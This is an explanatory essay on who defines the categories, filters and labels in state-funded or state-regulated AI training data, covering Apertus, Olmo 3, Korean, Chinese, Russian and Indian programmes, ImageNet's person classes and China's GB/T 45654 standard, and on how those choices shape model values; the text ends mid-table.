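# Who chooses the categories in publicly curated AI training data, and how the choice shapes a model's values

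## Public training data and the categories inside it

Publicly curated training data is data for training AI models that a state or public body selects, labels, funds or sets binding rules for. Whoever assembles this data has to sort it, for example by marking a page as French or as spam, or a question as factual or controversial. A category scheme is the set of classes used for sorting, with their definitions, boundaries and rules for doubtful cases. A label is the category attached to one item, and an annotator is a person who attaches labels under written instructions. In web-sized collections, programs attach nearly all the labels. Many schemes include a residual category, such as "other", for items that fit none of the named classes.

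### How a model learns from data

A language model is a mathematical function with millions or billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. Given a stretch of text, it returns a probability for every token (a word or a piece of one) that might come next. In pretraining, the first and largest stage, developers run a very large corpus through the model and adjust the parameters a little at a time, so that the token which really came next gets a higher probability. The quantity they minimise is the loss, the model's average surprise over the $T$ tokens of the corpus:

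$$L(\theta) = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the parameters and $x_t$ for the token at position $t$. Categories enter the formula as soon as developers divide the corpus. Suppose they sort it into $K$ classes and draw a share $w_k$ of the tokens from class $k$. On average they are then minimising

$$L(\theta) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k L_k(\theta)$$

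where $L_k$ is the average loss on text of class $k$ alone. If a class gets twice the share, mistakes on its text count twice as much. A class with share zero drops out of the sum, and the model learns about its subject only from what other classes happen to mention.

Fine-tuning is later training on chosen data that adjusts how a model answers. The data can be worked examples, each a request with a good reply, or sets of scored replies to the same request, which are used to make the high-scoring kind more likely. Fine-tuning uses far less data than pretraining. Apertus, a language model from two Swiss federal universities and the national supercomputing centre, was pretrained on 15 trillion tokens (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025, *Apertus*). Its fine-tuning data included about 4.2 million worked examples, 226 of which dealt with the charter of principles that the team wrote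 for the model.

In *A taxonomy of the data involved in developing, using and monitoring AI* (2025), the Open Data Institute objects to describing training data as a single "blob". Its taxonomy also includes test data, benchmarks and reference data, which consists of the word lists and knowledge bases that developers use while preparing a training set. A list of obscene words, for example, is reference data, and it is also a small category scheme that few people outside the project will look at.

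### What "model values" means

Model values are a model's stable tendencies in what it favours, condemns or refuses on contested questions, as measured from its answers. A single answer is poor evidence of a stable tendency. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) reports a test in which researchers gave GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 each item five times, with little randomness in the settings. When the models guessed the emoji for a tweet, over half the items drew inconsistent answers, but both models answered consistently on mathematics. This is better taken as a warning about method than as a finding about values, because guessing an emoji is very different from condemning or excusing something, and both models are now old.

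Chetvergov, Ukolov and colleagues (2026) ran a more direct test in *STONIC*, giving 35 model configurations the same 5,144 situations in several formats: rate each possible response alone, choose between two responses, or write a free answer. Results can differ between formats. In one situation, the model GLM-4.7 gave its highest rating to a response about support and financial advice, picked a different response in all eight forced choices, and wrote a free answer about legal options and safety. Across the 17 configurations with usable data, the typical model chose the response it had rated higher about 73% of the time, counting ties as half. Swapping the order of the two options shifted the choices in all 18 configurations that qualified for that check. The team could not establish for any configuration that ratings and free answers share one value profile, partly because the software used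 to identify values in free text detected too little to score.

Other results better support measuring a model's values. *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models* (2026) reports that rewording a prompt mostly changes how strongly a model expresses a value, and seldom changes whether the model supports or opposes it. In *Knowing But Not Doing* (2026), a model's descriptions of its own values changed moderately with the wording, while its decisions in value-guided tasks hardly changed. A claim that a dataset made a model more hostile to strikes is therefore testable, but the test has to use several wordings, present the options in both orders, and be run repeatedly, both before and after the data changes.

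### Building, paying and regulating

States get involved in three ways, and national dataset programmes often combine them. A state may build the data itself. In *Guidelines and best practices for making government datasets ready for AI* (2026), the UK government asks public bodies that are planning a dataset to define its tagging schemas and what "accurate", "complete" and "valid" mean in context. The public body then keeps the category scheme and has the power to change it.

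A state may also fund a model and leave the sorting of its training data to others. According to *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026), the decision to build Apertus followed the launch of Alps, a publicly funded Swiss supercomputer with 11,000 processors suited to AI training. The project's researchers drew up its filters and charter.

A state may instead regulate data in private hands. The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content, and there is a template for it. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (2026) grades several of these summaries. Apertus scored highest, with 92.90% for transparency and 97.14% for usefulness. The Polish model Bielik scored 88.02% and 71.11%, losing points because its list of public sources referred readers to outside documents. Such a rule governs how developers describe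 a corpus but leaves them free to sort it as they like. It also reaches beyond private firms, since the makers of Apertus completed a summary even though public money paid for much of the model.

### One page through the pipeline

A farm workers' union in French-speaking Switzerland might publish a web page that explains how a seasonal worker can contest a dismissal and quotes racist insults that members reported hearing from foremen. The page might enter the data pipeline for Apertus or the one for Olmo 3, a model from the Allen Institute for AI, an American non-profit. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes that model's data work in detail.

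Both projects start by choosing a source, and both rely mainly on Common Crawl, a huge public archive of web pages. The Apertus team took sites' robots.txt files, which tell crawlers what to leave alone, from January 2025 and applied them to everything crawled since 2013. This removed about 8% of the English tokens and 4% of the rest. The union's page is dropped if its site blocked AI crawlers by then, but kept if no robots.txt file is available, because the team treated a missing file as permission. *MixtureVitae* (2025), a dataset of openly licensed text, includes government and international sites from a list of approved domains, and pages from other sites if a search finds a permissive licence. A labour ministry's page on dismissal would qualify by its domain, while the union's page would have to state a permissive licence.

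The Olmo 3 team next used a small classifier to guess each document's language and kept only English, which removed the French page. Together with rules on spam, length and repetition, this step cut 252.6 billion documents to 38.8 billion. The Apertus corpus has 1,811 languages. Its toxicity classifiers cover only nine, including French, and its quality filters cover only the twenty with the most text, so a page in a language with little text gets neither check.

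Suppose the union also posts an English version, which can continue through the Olmo 3 pipeline. The team next removed duplicates, which required deciding what counts as the same page. It treated near-copies that differ only in a header or footer as one document and kept the most recently crawled copy. If forty local branches reposted the union's advice, the team would keep one copy and remove the other thirty-nine. Deduplication reduced the pool from 38.7 billion documents to 9.7 billion.

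To sort pages by subject, the Olmo 3 team used WebOrganizer, a scheme of 24 topics. Wettig, Lo and colleagues built it with some funding from the US National Science Foundation and presented it in *Organize the Web* (2025). They reviewed existing web directories, drafted definitions, had a large language model sort sample pages, and rewrote the definitions where the model's labels were uncertain. Each page gets only its most prominent topic, and its later share of the training data depends on that topic. The union's page could plausibly go to "Crime & Law", "Finance & Business" (which includes human resources), "Politics" (which includes social issues and activism) or "Industrial" (which includes agriculture).

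A filter is a rule or classifier that keeps or drops items before training. The Olmo 3 team trained its quality classifier using instruction data, chat logs and a set of long-form explanations as examples of good text, and a sample of ordinary web pages as examples of bad text. "Quality" here means resemblance to the good examples. The team split each of 24 topics into 20 quality tiers, which gives 480 cells. In the published example curve, the bottom 40% of a topic is dropped and the top 5% appears seven times.

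Quality filters also affect which subjects appear in training data, whether or not anyone intends it. Wettig and colleagues took FineWeb-Edu, a filter that scores pages for educational value, copied only the mix of topics and formats it produced, and picked pages at random within that mix. This recovered 84% of the filter's average gain on tests, but only 35% for a second filter, DCLM-fasttext, so the pattern is not general. A filter's effects can also carry over into later training sets. *OPEN-1B* (2026), a small model built to be auditable, relied on the quality filters already applied to its source datasets and added no filtering of its own.

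The quoted insults matter for the safety filter. The Apertus team trained its classifiers on text that had already been scored for bias by race and origin, gender and sexuality, religion, or ability, and for violence and abuse. Any item with a score above zero counted as toxic. The team then removed the 5% of documents in each language with the highest predicted toxicity. Because the percentage is fixed, the filter removes the same proportion whether a language's web pages are foul or polite, so whether the union's French page is kept depends on how the other French pages score. Testing would show whether the classifier can distinguish reporting an insult from making one, and pages that document abuse are good cases to check by hand, since they could be removed by mistake. Some filter designers openly accept such losses. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), an experiment on how text about AI affects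 a model's conduct, used a keyword list that flagged 9.30% of the pretraining data and was designed to catch too much rather than miss anything.

The remaining data gets a share of the mix, the $w_k$ in the formula above. The Olmo 3 team trained many tiny models on different mixes, tested them, and computed the mix with the best predicted scores. The shares of science and software rose steeply. When the team checked the mix on larger models, average performance improved, but 13 of 54 tasks got worse. The best mix depends heavily on the test used. When Wettig and colleagues tuned a mix for MMLU, an exam-style benchmark, the share of "Science & Technology" grew most. Tuning for HellaSwag, a test of everyday common sense, increased the shares of "Home & Hobbies" and "Fashion & Beauty". The OPEN-1B team set each source's share by its size on disk.

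At the fine-tuning stage, the items to label are questions about the subject of the union's page rather than the page itself. The Apertus team used the language model Qwen3-32B to sort prompts into 380,537 ordinary and 72,698 controversial ones (the second figure includes some prompts added from other collections). A standard scoring model graded replies to the ordinary prompts. For controversial prompts, Qwen3-32B graded the replies from 1 to 9 against the project's charter. "May an employer dismiss a worker for striking?" could be classed as a legal question with a correct answer or as a political one, and the label determines which standard applies. Volunteers from the two universities supplied 800 labels to check the sorting. The classifier reached 73% accuracy, and the volunteers were unanimous on only 52% of the items.

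The test questions come last. Hernández-Cano and colleagues derived one safety test from their charter and sorted possible failures into nine classes, from "enabling discrimination" to "undermining humanitarian or international efforts". That test does not count harms outside the nine. Test questions also affect later training data, because developers use scores to set the mix. If few questions involve employment law, text about it gets little space in the next corpus. Earlier choices also persist in a model's parameters. In *Apertus 1.5*, Xu, Turki and colleagues (2026) continued training from the first version's parameters, so the new models still carry the effects of the 2025 filters. The team now counts "open values" among the things a fully open project should publish.

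### Why a category scheme is more than a description

A scheme determines which differences between documents are kept and which are lost. Once the forty reposts are merged into one document, nobody can tell from the corpus that forty branches thought the advice worth repeating. Wettig and colleagues wanted few classes, each with a reasonable presence in the corpus, so they put mathematics in "Science & Technology" and philosophy in "Literature". A developer using their scheme can double the share of "Literature" by changing one number, but would need a new scheme to double the share of philosophy alone.

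A classification scheme also needs a place for pages that fit none of its categories. WebOrganizer has no "other" topic, so such a page goes to the nearest topic, and its label doesn't show the poor fit. In the companion scheme of 24 formats, the class "Spam / Ads" also takes pages with "no apparent purpose", so a developer who removes spam removes those pages too. The WebOrganizer team wrote that there are many valid ways to divide the web and that its own is not a definite "ground truth".

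The standard work on classification is *Sorting Things Out* (1999), by the information scholar Geoffrey Bowker and the sociologist Susan Leigh Star. They say an ideal classification would have one consistent principle, classes that never overlap, and a place for everything, but no working scheme they studied met those conditions. People make a scheme work through local compromises, which over time get built into forms and software, where users no longer notice them. The book's most severe case is apartheid South Africa, where officials had to give each person one racial class and some families ended up divided between classes. Bowker and Star use the word "torque" for the strain on people whose lives don't fit a scheme. They also describe American nurses who drew up a classification of nursing work because hospitals overlooked tasks that had no code. The classification helped the nurses but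 also made them easier to supervise.

In a guide to working critically with datasets, Ciston (2025) cites research by Wouter Van Rossem and Annalisa Pelizza on how European states record migrants. Some countries divided fields such as "education level" and "marital status" more finely than others, and the divisions reflected how each state saw the people it was registering.

The philosopher Ian Hacking added that people, unlike objects, may react to how they are categorized. In "Making Up People" (1986) and later essays, he described a "looping effect". Experts name a kind of person, and some people who learn that the name applies to them begin to act and understand themselves differently. The experts then revise their description because it no longer fits, and the process starts again. His best-known example is multiple personality. In the early 1970s a patient with the diagnosis typically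 had two or three personalities; by Hacking's account the average was seventeen within about a decade. Hacking was writing about clinics and institutions, so applying the idea to training data is an extrapolation, but a plausible one. If a public scheme marks some group's way of writing as toxic or low in quality, members who want to reach readers through AI systems have a reason to write differently, and the next crawl will collect what they write.

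Realists about categories accept much of this but deny that it makes categories arbitrary. Gold differs from lead whatever anyone calls them. People took jade for a single stone until chemists found that the name covered two minerals, so a category can be mistaken. The philosopher Richard Boyd extended the point to kinds with blurred edges, such as species. He argued that a kind is real when some mechanism keeps a cluster of properties together, so that someone who knows a few of them can predict the others. Looping does not obviously defeat this account. Rachel Cooper, replying to Hacking in 2004, argued that kinds of people can change in response to classification and still be natural kinds. Dogs, for example, changed because people sorted and bred them, but they are still a real kind of animal.

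The realist reply is right about some training-data categories and much weaker for others. The label "English" on a Polish page is an error from any perspective. Topics are less clear-cut. Wettig and colleagues had an algorithm group their corpus by similarity into 24 unnamed clusters. The clusters matched the topics moderately well (0.46, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect match) and the formats hardly at all (0.13). The topics therefore follow some structure that the team did not simply invent, although the measure of similarity came from a trained model and the team set the number of clusters. The low score for formats does not show that they are unreal. A cook and a botanist group plants differently, and both groupings support good predictions about different things. The realist reply is weakest for "controversial", because the Apertus volunteers were not unanimous on nearly half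 the items and another team could defensibly have drawn the line elsewhere.

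## Finding out who sets the categories today

The Apertus project is open enough for an outsider to find out who decided what "controversial" would mean for it. Tracing a category means asking who commissioned the dataset, who drafted the category and its definition, who attached the labels, and who can change the scheme. A scheme's custodian is the body that maintains it and can change it.

### Two labels in a Swiss model

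The two universities behind Apertus commissioned it, and their researchers defined what counted as a controversial prompt. They sorted the prompts with Qwen3-32B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, which has not published the data it trained the model on. Where the Swiss definition left room for judgment, the labels depended on what the model had learned in Alibaba's training. That doesn't make the labels wrong, but it means Alibaba helped decide them despite having no part in the project. An easy way to check for this influence is to run the same instructions through another developer's model and read the prompts whose class changes. The project team maintains the definition and can change it for a later version.

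The toxicity filter's headings for bias and abuse come from Toxic Commons, a dataset that the French company Pleias published in 2024. Pleias wanted to clean up old public-domain texts, many of them scanned, and had Meta's Llama 3.1 model score the passages. The Apertus team trained its French classifier on such scores.

Suppose the filter drops the farm workers' page because it quotes foremen's insults. A French company chose the category, an American company's model scored the examples, and Swiss researchers set the cut-off. The union should complain to the Swiss researchers because they can move the cut-off in an afternoon, whereas changing what "toxic" means would require new labels and a new classifier.

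### South Korea: a ministry pays and five companies plan

South Korea's Ministry of Science and ICT runs a competition to build national foundation models, large general-purpose models that others can adapt. On 27 August 2026, it opened 29 of the project's datasets to the public on AI Hub, a state data portal. They hold about 35.4 million items, or 1.56 trillion tokens. According to the news report *과기정통부, '독파모' 학습 데이터 29종 개방⋯1.56조 토큰 규모* (최, 2026), the ministry funded the data but did not impose one scheme. Each of the five competing companies used the project's data budget to carry out its own data plan, designed to suit its strategy.

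The datasets have little in common. Naver Cloud collected video clips and wrote text and spoken questions about them. NC AI worked from manufacturing documents and recordings of calls to public complaint lines, and LG AI Research gathered data for robots in Korean homes. Upstage supplied about a trillion tokens of pretraining text, nearly two thirds of the whole release, so its rules for keeping and dropping text matter more than any other contributor's.

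As the competition's terms required, the companies then gave everything they had built to two public-interest bodies: the National Information Society Agency (NIA), which released the data with the ministry, and the Telecommunications Technology Association (TTA), a standards body. The two bodies checked the data's quality, looked for personal data and harmful content, and removed material with restrictive licences. In doing so, they applied a category themselves, "harmful". They can hold back a dataset, but to redefine a label they would need the company that designed it, or money to label the items again.

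The most value-laden part of the release is a set of about 10,000 red-teaming items, which is also one of its smallest parts. SK Telecom wrote these prompts to provoke a model into bad answers so that developers can find and fix the faults. The announcement described the items as reflecting Korean law and values that are "보편적" in Korean society. Here the word means "widely shared among Koreans" rather than "universal", its usual English translation, so a survey could test the claim. The announcement cited no guidelines or survey. SK Telecom therefore appears to have decided which values Koreans share, with the NIA and TTA checking the result.

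"Korean law" needs tracing too. The National Security Act punishes praise of North Korea, so an item that follows the law closely could count such praise as a harmful answer, and a developer in another country might not expect that. This matters beyond SK Telecom because anyone may download the items. *'독파모' 학습데이터 29종 푼다…1.56조 토큰 'AI허브' 개방* (김, 2026) reports that the government wants Korean companies and researchers to use the release to build their own models and safety technology.

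When an agency buys training data, the category choices can be visible earlier. The same ministry is spending 8.7 billion won in two rounds on training data for the competing teams to share. 강 (2026) reported in *독자 AI 모델에 87억 규모 '교재' 투입…문제·전공책에 강의영상까지* that the ministry published a draft specification for the second round in August, which includes exam problems, university textbooks and recorded lectures. The draft stage is the best time for an outsider to object, because the buyer has written down what it wants and no contractor has started work.

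### China: known institutions, unpublished rules

On 15 September 2026 the Cyber Security Association of China released the Chinese Internet Basic Corpus 4.0, the fourth in a series of text collections for training language models. According to *中文互联网基础语料 4.0 发布* (2026), from the technology site IT之家, the Central Cyberspace Affairs office, which oversees the Chinese internet, guided the work. The association carried it out with CNCERT, the national centre for responding to network emergencies, and with companies including the search firm Baidu, the speech-technology firm iFlytek and the question-and-answer site Zhihu. A committee of the association had arranged for them to pool their text.

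That identifies the commissioner and some of the suppliers. Much less is clear about how the text was processed before release. The association described the processing only as strict and careful, and did not name any classes or rules for doubtful cases, or say who wrote them. Outsiders who register and pass a verification step can download the data and study what the association kept, but they would need the original pool to study what it removed.

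Even the custodian is easy to misidentify. The first corpus in the series came out in December 2023. Digital Policy Alert's *Announced Chinese Basic AI Corpus* credits it to the association's committee on AI security, while The Decoder's *CCP releases politically approved LLM dataset with 50 billion tokens* says the same committee belongs to the Cyberspace Administration of China, the state regulator. The association is the publisher, so the scheme is formally its own. But it works under the regulator's guidance and is unlikely to change a sensitive category without the regulator's consent, so anyone who wants a change would probably need both to agree.

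The corpus is small. Its 120 GB would hold about 40 billion Chinese characters if it were all plain text, compared with the 15 trillion tokens used for Apertus. A reporter for The Decoder judged the first release too small to train a capable model alone, but useful as part of a mix or for later adjustment. Because a body close to the regulator has vetted the text, using it should also help a developer comply with China's national standard for training data. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, has translated a draft of that standard.

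The association's corpus was one of three datasets released that afternoon, and different organizations made the other two. According to 网易's *中文互联网基础语料4．0等三类高质量数据集正式发布* (2026), CNCERT built a cybersecurity dataset with research institutes and security companies. It also worked with an institute of the Chinese Academy of Sciences on 100,000 texts and 100,000 images for research on detecting AI-generated content. All three datasets are on the same platform, so a user can't tell from the platform's name whose categories a dataset contains.

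China's scientific corpus comes from another part of the state. The academy's National Science Library and nearly 100 research institutions built the Aocang corpus, named after a Qin dynasty granary, and presented it in Shanghai in July 2026. China Daily's *China unveils corpus to push advanced tech research* (2026) lists its contents as 150 million research papers, 120 million patents, 5 million books and more than 320 petabytes of scientific data. A system supported by more than 520 software tools cleans, organises and enriches the material. The academy's model, ScienceOne, uses the corpus, which the developers are also connecting to commercial models such as Doubao and Qwen.

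The library's staff are the obvious people to ask about the scheme, but they probably did not invent all of it. Journals have already sorted papers by field, and patent offices have given every patent a code from an international classification administered by the World Intellectual Property Organization in Geneva. If Aocang keeps those codes, that organization maintains some of Aocang's categories.

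Officials above both projects choose subjects before anyone sorts a document. The academy reported on its plans for a national research corpus at a National Data Administration news conference in June, according to 澎湃新闻's *中国科学院：加快国家人工智能应用中试基地和国家级科研语料库建设* (2026). Also in June, the administration published a draft plan for datasets by industry. Jiang (2026), in *The world faces an AI data crunch*, lists the sectors it is meant to cover by 2028: scientific research, manufacturing, agriculture, energy, transport, finance, healthcare, education, e-commerce, and newer fields such as autonomous driving. Law and the arts are not on Jiang's list. A ministry can therefore shape a corpus by deciding which subjects to fund, even if it defines none of the labels.

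### Russia: a rating before a published scheme

Russia's programme is at an earlier stage, and it is unusually easy to tell who commissioned it. Alexander Zhuravsky, deputy head of the president's directorate for public projects, told a cultural forum in St Petersburg on 24 September 2026 that President Putin had ordered a national corpus for training AI (ПРАЙМ, *В России появится база данных для обучения нейросетей*, 2026). The presidential staff is preparing the corpus with the Academy of Sciences, the largest Russian AI companies and universities. Zhuravsky wants models trained on it to fit Russia's "cultural code" and reflect the country's values as well as its knowledge. He did not say which of the partners would draft the categories, or who would settle a disagreement between the academy and a company.

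Zhuravsky also said that foreign models operating officially in Russia should train on the corpus and have a "rating of desirable and correct answers" for use on Russian territory. The rating would apply directly to a model's answers, much like the scored replies that developers use in fine-tuning, while the corpus would affect them through its text. A regulator could also use the rating to decide which foreign models to allow, so a company might have to match it even if it had never used the corpus. Whoever writes the rating will probably have more influence over model values than whoever chooses the documents.

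The wording puts "desirable" and "correct" on one scale, so the same scale could cover the boiling point of water, which has a correct answer, and whether a war was justified, which may have an answer that somebody considers desirable. If the published scheme keeps one score for both, outsiders will not be able to tell whether a model lost points for a factual error or a disagreement. The president's office has announced the project but has not yet named the person who sets the categories. Whether this sort of control amounts to political capture is a separate question from who that person is.

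### India: categories chosen during collection

India's language programme, Bhashini, started with the opposite problem. Many Indian languages had no digital text to sort, so the programme had to create some. Bhashini operates under the Digital India Corporation and the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology. At a conference in New Delhi in December 2026, its chief executive, Amitabh Nag, said that workers at first brought pictures to people in the field, who talked about them aloud and translated what they had said (webindia123, *Data is the oil for AI models*).

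When speakers are recorded describing pictures, whoever chooses the pictures also limits the vocabulary. If the pictures show tractors and school desks but no funeral, the recordings will contain few words for mourning, and labels written afterwards can't supply the missing words. Anyone tracing who set the categories in collected data should therefore ask for the pictures and the speaking instructions as well as the list of labels.

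State governments now run many of the collection campaigns in partnership with Bhashini, the national programme, using either paid contributors or volunteers. In Goa, the chief minister launched a campaign for Konkani. Bhashini and the state are both commissioners in a sense, so a speaker who dislikes how a campaign treats a dialect might need to approach either.

Anyone who makes "Konkani" a category has to decide which scripts to include. People write the language in several, including Devanagari, Kannada and Roman letters, but Goa's official language law recognises it in Devanagari. A campaign that follows the law would leave out many prayer books and plays, because Goan Catholics have long written in Roman script. India's constitution lists 22 languages, including Konkani, which Parliament added by an amendment in 1992. Lepcha, whose oral stories Nag said were disappearing, is not on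 the list. If a dataset uses the constitutional list as its set of languages, it includes Konkani and excludes Lepcha without any engineer on the project having made that choice, and only Parliament can change the list.

### Inherited categories

A project inherits a category when someone chooses a ready-made word list, taxonomy or dataset that contains it, and nobody on the project chooses the category itself. The best-documented case is ImageNet, an image collection that computer scientists at Princeton and Stanford introduced in 2009. It grew to over 14 million images in 21,841 classes (Prabhu and Birhane 2020, *Large Datasets*). Many of the systems that transformed computer vision in the 2010s trained on part of it.

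The ImageNet team took its classes from WordNet, a dictionary-like database of English that psychologists and linguists at Princeton had been building since the 1980s. WordNet groups words with the same meaning into "synsets" and arranges these in a tree, with "scuba diver" below "person". The team collected pictures from websites such as Flickr and had workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, sort them into the classes (The Art Newspaper, 2019).

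A dictionary has good reason to include insults, since people use them and readers look them up. When the ImageNet team adopted WordNet's category tree, the same entries became labels for photographs of strangers. WordNet's editors never proposed "bad person" as a description of anyone's picture, and the ImageNet team didn't invent the label.

ImageNet's makers later audited the 2,832 classes under "person" and published the work as *Towards Fairer Datasets* (2019). They first sorted the classes by the harm a label could do. They found 438 "offensive" classes, which ImageNet's statement defines as those that insult in any context, such as racial slurs. They also found 1,155 "sensitive" classes, defined as those that may offend when someone applies them wrongly, such as religion or sexual orientation. Together, these 1,593 unsafe classes make up 56% of the total.

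That left 1,239 classes that the team provisionally called safe. To test whether a photograph could show each one, raters scored how easily the word brings an image to mind, on a scale up to 5. "Scuba diver" and "bridegroom" scored 5.0 and "ballplayer" 4.6. Only 158 classes, fewer than 6% of the original 2,832, were both safe and easy to picture. The other 1,081 were harmless words for things a photograph can't show, like whether a man is somebody's nephew. A model trained on such a class will instead learn incidental features of the pictures, such as age or clothing.

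The auditors concluded that at most 158 person classes should stay. ImageNet then removed 2,702 of these classes from the full dataset, leaving 130. Graduate students at the university did much of the sorting by offensiveness, and another group could have defined "sensitive" differently. The 1,000-class version that most researchers use did not change, because it had only three person classes, all harmless.

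Removing a class from the original dataset does not remove it from copies. Prabhu and Birhane found WordNet's classes in other large image sets, including Tiny Images, whose makers withdrew it in 2020 after press coverage of the slurs among its labels. In a collection from the Chinese company Tencent, they found at least 315 of the 1,593 classes that the ImageNet team had flagged as unsafe, including "orphan" and "mamma's boy". Their paper mistakenly calls the 1,593 classes "non-imageable", which is a separate test. Second-hand accounts often contain small errors like this, so it is better to take figures from the dataset's custodian. A statement about "ImageNet's categories" also needs a date, because ImageNet exists in several versions, which Luccioni and Crawford compare in *The Nine Lives of ImageNet*.

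Current public datasets still inherit categories, usually with much milder results. In 2025, HPLT, an EU-funded project coordinated by a university in Prague, released a web corpus of about 30 trillion tokens in nearly 200 languages. Each document can have a label for its register, or kind of writing, such as narrative, opinion or instructions. A classifier from the University of Turku in Finland assigns the labels. The Turku group adapted its scheme from one that American linguists had developed for English web pages, using examples sorted by ordinary internet users.

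The linguists designed their scheme carefully, and the Turku researchers tested it on languages other than English. But a developer who uses the label to reduce the share of "opinion" in a Swahili corpus is relying on a distinction that began with American readers of English. The developer could find out whether it suits Swahili web pages by checking a few hundred documents by hand.

### A procedure for tracing a category

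The steps below start from one label on one item, because a general question about "the categories" tends to get a general answer.

1. Write down the exact label, the dataset's full name and the version. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence publishes a collection called CCI4.0, which has nothing to do with Basic Corpus 4.0 beyond a similar name. BAAI's *CCI4.0-M2 v1 Dataset Documentation* lists 5.2 terabytes of Chinese web pages and 22 of English, far more than the association's 120 gigabytes.
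2. Find the definition that the annotators or the labelling program actually used. It may be in a technical paper, an annotation manual, the project's code, or the prompt that the team gave to a language model. A press release is rarely enough.
3. Find out who or what attached the label. If a program did it, identify the examples that trained the program, and repeat steps 1 and 2 for the labels on those examples.
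4. Compare the list of classes with older schemes in the same field. Identical wording, or a class that makes no sense for the present purpose, suggests inheritance.
5. Read the order, tender or contract behind the dataset, and mark which classes the buyer specified and which the supplier added.
6. Look through the version history for the last change to the scheme and find out who approved it. If there has never been one, send the supposed custodian a single mislabelled item and ask for a correction. The reply, or the office to which the custodian forwards the request, will show who has the power.

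### Where the trail stops

Contractors often make it hard to find out who set the categories. A ministry may know only that a company delivered the agreed number of items, while the company passed the labelling to another firm that never shared its instructions. SK Telecom's items could be hard to trace for this reason, since the public account names the company but no authors. A buyer can prevent the problem by requiring the supplier to hand over the instructions, the list of subcontractors and the record of doubtful cases along with the data, since getting them after delivery depends on the supplier's goodwill.

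Guidelines may also exist but be unpublished. This seems likely for Basic Corpus 4.0, because nobody can process text strictly without rules. An outsider can then only infer the guidelines, for example by checking which pages from one of the corpus's public sources are missing and looking for a pattern. This can reveal a large gap, such as the absence of every page on a particular strike, but not the reason for it, because a topic rule, a broken crawler and a copyright complaint would all produce the same gap.

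A less obvious break in the trail occurs when a classifier is trained on somebody else's labels, because every document in the chain may be public and still not fully show who set the categories. Apertus's documentation points to Toxic Commons, which points to scores from Llama 3.1. The trail ends there because Meta has not published the data used to train that model. Someone tracing the categories can still test the classifier by giving it pairs of texts that differ in one respect and checking which pairs it scores differently.

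Poor records make all of this harder. *The Data We Don't See* (Noh, 2026) cites an audit of more than 1,800 training datasets by the Data Provenance Initiative, a research group that traces where training data comes from. In Noh's summary, over half the licences were in the wrong category and more than 70% of the datasets lacked important attribution information. The audit dealt with rights to the data. Records of who wrote a label's definition are probably worse, because gaps in them seldom lead to lawsuits.

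## Reading a category scheme for its value judgments

Someone with a written category scheme can find many of its value judgments before anyone trains a model on the data. These judgments are often in class boundaries, quotas and pass marks, which look like technical settings. A reader can find most of them by asking six questions.

1. What is the unit? A scheme may sort words, documents, whole websites or a model's answers. When the unit is large, acceptable material goes out along with the offending part.
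2. Which distinctions are fine and which are coarse? Designers tend to split what they want to count or control separately. Count the classes for each subject, and any quotas attached to them.
3. What goes into the residual categories? Write down a few items that would end up there and work out what happens to them. Deletion is much riskier than a second look.
4. What shares a class? Look for pairs that a reasonable person would treat differently, such as an insult and a court report that quotes it.
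5. Where does the threshold lie? Turn every percentage into a number of items, and find out who does the counting.
6. Which kind of error costs more? Compare what happens to a developer who wrongly keeps an item with what happens to one who wrongly removes it.

### A Chinese standard to practise on

China's GB/T 45654-2025 is a detailed and, in places, openly political standard for companies that offer generative AI to the public, mainly through services that could shape public opinion or mobilise people. It has been in force since 1 November 2025. An appendix lists 31 "main safety risks" of training data and generated content (Standardization Administration of China, *Cybersecurity technology—Basic security requirements for generative artificial intelligence service*, 2025; English translation in CSET, *Cybersecurity Technology*, 2026).

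The standard came from TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards. Its preface names 41 drafting organisations, including 23 companies, among them Baidu, Alibaba Cloud, Huawei Cloud and DeepSeek. An electronics standards institute is listed first, followed by CNCERT, which also worked on the Basic Corpus. The list also includes universities and a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security. None of the 41 is a news organisation or publisher, although the scheme affects which news a model learns from.

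Companies seem to have influenced the rules. TC260's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), the forerunner of the final standard, required anyone building on another company's foundation model to use one filed with the authorities. The committee dropped this requirement from the draft it opened for comment in May 2024. *What's in China's new national standard on GAI service safety?* (Geopolitechs, 2024) attributes the change to objections from industry and experts. The forerunner and the final standard both list 31 risks.

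The "T" in GB/T marks a recommended standard. Under the *Standardization Law of the People's Republic of China* (2017), organisations must follow mandatory standards, while the state only encourages them to adopt recommended ones. This standard probably has more force in practice. Providers must assess their services' safety when they file with the regulator, and SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards, described the 2024 forerunner as setting a clear standard for that assessment. The introduction to the 2025 version also mentions filing. A company that ignores the standard would presumably have to satisfy the regulator another way. But CSET finds it unclear how enforceable the stricter measures are when Chinese companies compete so hard and release models so quickly.

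### Websites, items and answers

The standard requires a provider to check a random sample of a source before collecting from it. If over 5% of the content is "illegal and unhealthy", the provider may not collect from that source. The provider filters the data it does collect item by item, and later tests the finished model's answers.

A note defines a source as a domain name, a data provider, an open dataset "or the like". Which definition an AI company uses can affect which sites it may use. Suppose a publisher runs two equally large news sites, one with 6% offending articles and one with 2%. If the company counts by domain, it must drop the first site, but if it counts by publisher, the average is 4% and it can use both.

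The definition of a source matters even more under a companion standard, the Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity technology—Security specification for generative artificial intelligence pre-training and fine-tuning data* (2025). Each source must supply at least 1% of the data of its type, and text in one language is a type. Read literally, this allows at most 100 sources of Chinese text. A web crawl covers millions of sites, so a provider could comply only by counting a whole crawl as one source. A local newspaper would then pass or fail with the rest of the crawl. The rule belongs to a clause that requires several sources for each type of data, so the drafters were probably trying to ensure variety.

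### Fine and coarse classes

The 31 risks fall into five groups. The appendices also set minimum sizes for the provider's keyword library and for the set of questions used to test the model.

| Group | Classes | Residual class | Keywords per class | Test questions per class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violations of socialist core values | 8 | Other content prohibited by law | 200 | 50 |
| Discrimination | 9 | Other discrimination | 100 | 50 |
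| Commercial violations | 5 | Other commercial violations | No minimum | 20 |
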